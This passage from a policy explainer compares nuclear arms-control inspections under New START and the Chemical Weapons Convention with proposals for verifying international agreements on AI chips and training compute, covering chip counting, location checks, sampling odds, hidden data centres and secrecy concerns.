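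Small excesses matter less than how many warheads either side could now add. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 on its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines, though this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. The added warheads would mostly go on existing missiles, so the launcher count could stay the same while the arsenals grew.

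### Cooperative monitoring from space

Some researchers think arms control will have to manage without visits for a while. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, Igor Morić of Princeton University and a co-author at the federation propose "cooperative technical means". The two sides would agree to use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's fixed and mobile launchers and track the number and location of heavy bombers.

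Unlike ordinary spying, this involves the host's cooperation. A host can make satellite monitoring much easier, as the Soviet Union did when it opened the shelter roofs at its SS-25 bases. A government can also show commercial images to allies or the public without revealing what its secret satellites can do. No foreign officer has to enter a base, which avoids the arguments about visas and flights that Russia raised in 2022.

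But cooperative monitoring would not replace the New START inspectors, because a satellite can't look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads. An agreement that relied on it would probably have to limit launchers and bombers, and accept a good deal of uncertainty about warheads. It would also depend on the host's continued cooperation, since a government that had lost interest could leave the roofs closed, much as Russia closed its bases to inspectors.

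### What remained in December 2026

DTRA's work under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest example of what remains. The agency still escorts OPCW inspectors at declared Defense Department sites. The OPCW inspects places such as those that make toxic chemicals for research on protection against chemical weapons, which the convention lets members keep in small amounts.

Even this work was at risk in the autumn of 2026 for lack of money. The United States had not paid the $17 million it owed the OPCW for the year, about a fifth of the organisation's $90 million budget. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter from chemical weapons experts who warned that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections. The OPCW's financial advisers had said in July that this could start by mid-August.

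The Defense Threat Reduction Agency does not appear to have announced whether it has reassigned the people who inspected Russian missile bases, kept them in training or cut their posts. In July 2026, five months after New START expired, its website still described inspections under the treaty in the present tense. A new treaty would also need people from the State Department, the Energy Department's nuclear security programme and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists points to funding cuts at all three.

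In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had first raised the idea. According to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, they had also discussed visiting test sites, but the talks were informal and at an early stage. Such visits could build some trust, but they would not be inspections like those under New START, because China has accepted no limits and made no declaration for visitors to check.

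On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In the same magazine's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 that has produced no tangible results. The one hopeful detail was that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

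Inspections would be difficult to agree on in any three-way treaty. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a former head of the Russian Defence Ministry's treaty department, thinks they would be an unequal bargain between countries with unequal arsenals. Speaking to Averre (2026) for *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, he asked whether Russia would have to open its entire arsenal in return for seeing Britain's few nuclear submarines. The same objection applies to China, though less strongly as its arsenal grows.

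Fox News asked Trump whether he would insist on nuclear inspections. According to *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США* (2026), published by the Russian newspaper Kommersant just before the summit, he gave no clear answer, spoke of his good relations with Russia and China, and said he couldn't reveal what they were doing. The article's headline, that Trump had said inspections in Russia, China and the US were possible, is much more definite than the article itself.

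## Are these inspections a good precedent for agreements on AI computing power?

Governments have not decided whether inspectors will return to nuclear bases, and some researchers also want inspectors to visit data centres. They propose an international agreement on computing power, or "compute agreement", that would limit the AI chips states hold or the computation they use to train AI, or at least require states to report them.

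Companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, on thousands of specialised chips that run together for months. A state can declare these chips and an inspector can count them, whereas the data and algorithms that go into a model are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The chips also use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. It also estimates that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips.

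The proposals mostly cite the INF Treaty, START and New START, and rarely if ever name OSIA or DTRA. They also borrow heavily from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Some of what they borrow is recognisably OSIA's work. For example, Scher and Thiergart cite START's rules for portal monitoring when they suggest joint control of everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

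### What would inspectors do at a data centre?

Mauricio Baker made an early, detailed version of this comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), having done most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI. He argues that if governments prepare, the main difficulties of verifying a compute agreement would be no worse than those they overcame in nuclear treaties. Engineers would need a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments would need to start with a limited inspection system they could expand later, much as the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

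Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START. However, as he acknowledges, neither side seems to have tried cheating on a massive scale, so nobody knows how well the inspections would have caught it. Governments have alleged only one serious secret violation of these treaties, involving a Russian cruise missile, and that accusation came 13 years after the INF inspections had ended.

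He also outlines a system of chip inspections, to show that one is possible rather than to recommend it. The table compares his ideas, and some of Scher and Thiergart's, with what nuclear inspectors did.

| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for AI chips | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking missiles at a base against the declaration | Picking chips at random from the declared list and asking to see them | No, though identifiers that are hard to fake would help |
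| Watching the exits of a missile factory | Watching the exits of chip plants and data centres | No |
| Watching the destruction of missiles | Watching the destruction of old chips | No |
| Counting warheads under covers | Confirming what chips have computed without seeing the code | Yes, for most methods |
| Looking for undeclared bases by satellite | Looking for undeclared data centres through satellites, purchasing records and informants | No, but small sites are easy to hide |

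Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on the simpler tasks within a year. The inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to show that nobody moves them. This estimate assumes that governments everywhere would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates.

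A more technical approach would have each chip report its location. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years.

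Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. In one method, the operator records every job, and inspectors have parts of some jobs repeated in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the job accounts for the chip time the operator claimed for it. The operator must then show that too little chip time remains for a banned training run.

Another method is to divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training across many groups requires constantly exchanging large updates to the model, which the slow connections would prevent. Answering users' questions in text requires sending far less data, so it could continue. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, which makes this the closest equivalent in the proposals to a warhead cover. This method might stop working if developers found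 ways to train with less communication between groups.

Baker later worked on a broader plan with a team largely from the research organisation RAND. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of verification, each intended to detect violations on its own. Three of the layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need no new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a violator might have to keep many people quiet, though fewer as AI takes over more of the work.

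The other three layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Some of these devices could be added to existing chips, but a full system might need millions of them. Visiting inspectors would check that chips were where the operator said they were and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues treat cameras and searches for hidden clusters only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

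*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would need purpose-built hardware inside data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test for compliance without revealing the underlying data.

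Harack and colleagues seem more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart, who think states could verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon. They probably disagree about how much access inspectors could get. Scher and Thiergart would make up for missing technology with more intrusive visits, in some cases letting inspectors read a developer's code. Harack and colleagues assume that the chips may be doing secret work for armies and intelligence agencies, which would make such visits very hard for states to accept.

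### How much would counting chips establish?

The sampling formula for missiles applies to chips too, and inspectors could check far more chips than missiles. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips on a state's declared list are missing. Inspectors choose 300 from the list at random and ask to see them. Their chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The size of the stock hardly affects this result, but it does change how much a 1 percent gap matters. In a stock of one million chips, a 1 percent gap is 10,000 chips, which Baker uses as the low end of what a serious violation would need for a year. In a stock of ten million, 10,000 chips are only 0.1 percent, so inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of finding a gap that size.

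Inspections of AI chips would also need safeguards like those at missile bases. Ordinary serial numbers are too easy to fake, so a host could replace a missing chip with a substitute. The host could also claim that the missing chip had just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring each site to keep its chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, which would partly serve the same purpose as New START's freeze on movements.

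All 300 checks can succeed even if the state has another 50,000 chips in a hidden building, just as missile inspections can miss hidden missiles. A chip that is where it should be may also have been used for a banned training run over the past month. Inspectors can see an extra warhead on a missile, but a chip looks the same whatever it has computed.

Hidden sites may be a bigger problem for chips than they were for missiles. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run across distant sites, so 20 hidden clusters of that size might do the work of a single site with 100,000 chips.

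Scher and Thiergart want to track chips from the plants that make them, which is the same idea as American inspectors watching the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk. This would work better for new chips than for old ones, because millions of AI chips had already left the factories by 2024 and no central record showed where they were.

### Would states inspect each other?

A compute agreement would also have to settle who would supply the inspectors. Uppsala University has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms (separate checking arrangements that treaties set up) in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed it at a research event in April 2026. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, counts 33 treaties and reports that states inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases, while institutions supplied the inspectors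 in 47.4 percent of multilateral ones.

These are shares of mechanisms, not of treaties. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database but counts 31 agreements. It puts the bilateral figure at 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, states inspected each other in 53 percent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26 percent, and an existing outside body did so in 21 percent.

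For a deal between the United States and China, the obvious precedent is New START. Each country would send its own inspectors and escort the other's, and DTRA has experience of both. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions and rates compulsory hardware inventories as hard to introduce, because no central body has the power to demand them. A two-country agreement would not need such a body, because the two governments could exchange their lists of chips directly.

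A global agreement would probably need an international inspection body. If each of 50 members had to inspect all the others, there would be 2,450 inspector-host pairs, and few governments could staff their share. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backup. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so unlike with challenge inspections, no government would have to accuse another. DTRA would then mostly escort inspectors at American sites, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

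The figures can't show which arrangement works better. They describe what treaties provided for, and a provision may be common because negotiators found it easy to accept. Treaties with several mechanisms also have more weight in the figures than treaties with one. A widely used arrangement can still fail. Baker describes how the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement became the template for all the non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet inspectors working under it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991.

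### Objections to the analogy

Missiles are weapons, but the same chips can train a medical model or help build a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a banned object is present. The usual reply is that IAEA inspectors have worked in civilian nuclear power plants for decades. They measure the uranium and plutonium and check whether any is missing, without having to judge the owner's intentions. A compute agreement could similarly limit the amount of computation, whatever its purpose. This is a good reply, but it makes the IAEA's inspections a closer precedent than DTRA's missile inspections.

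Protecting each side's secrets is a harder problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, each side would want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this information, each side could also work out how quickly its rival can mobilise computing power, and perhaps which sites do national security work.

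Daley expects this to set off a vicious circle. The host worries about spying and shares less, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Critics there use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host worry more about spying. Better AI could make this worse, because it can help the other side learn more from records that seemed harmless when the host handed them over.

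He compares this with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

Nuclear negotiators found ways to protect secrets, such as New START's warhead covers. The nearest AI equivalent is confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets software the parties have agreed on examine private data and release only a result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

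Daley wants the host to be able to check what inspectors have collected and kept, because "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture". He accepts that nobody has shown such checks can work against a determined state. The warhead covers don't show it either, because they protected one missile during a short visit. Inspectors might receive records from a data centre for years, and a rival could combine those records with satellite images and other intelligence.

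He also thinks the two situations differ strategically. Some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that neither could escape the other's weapons. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept inspections by its rival, however well they protect its secrets.

AI methods also change much faster than inspection rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still mostly work, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. A model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, so a fixed limit would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent.

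The parties could deal with some of this by making the rules easy to update. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer. Baker and colleagues don't expect any agreement to hold back a given capability forever. They think verification could cover the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against them. This is a reasonable aim, though more modest than the INF Treaty's permanent ban.

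Qualified inspectors would be expensive. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But checking chip numbers, seals and gates doesn't require a senior AI engineer. Similarly, most of the monitors at Votkinsk were contractors. A smaller group of specialists could design the tests and investigate anything unusual.

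The number of visits might be manageable too. In 2023 Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and presumed that far fewer had advanced AI chips. By comparison, the IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year, and its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. The comparison is very rough, and the figures predate much of the recent construction. Developers could also link small sites together, and if inspectors had to visit those too, there could be thousands more sites to inspect.

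Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, even when it is measured accurately. Reasoning models can give better answers by computing for longer, so a developer may be able to add abilities without another training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

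Arms control has used rough measures before, such as START's standard warhead count for each type of missile. That rule could last for years because missiles changed slowly, but the parties to a compute agreement would have to keep revising their measures as the technology changed.

New START also shows that a country can stop inspections over an unrelated dispute, which better inspection methods can't prevent. Russia closed its bases to inspectors largely because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with how many warheads either side had. China or the United States could close its data centres over trade or Taiwan. Monitoring devices might keep recording for a while, but the host could switch them off.

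Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their licence. A state that ended inspections could then lose the use of its chips. But few governments would want to give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement step.

If inspections under an AI agreement stopped, satellites would help less than they did after New START inspections ended. The two countries could agree not to interfere with them, or to cooperate in using them, but an image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. There would also be less time, because a frontier training run takes only months, whereas more than two years passed between the last New START inspection and Russia's refusal of a new one.
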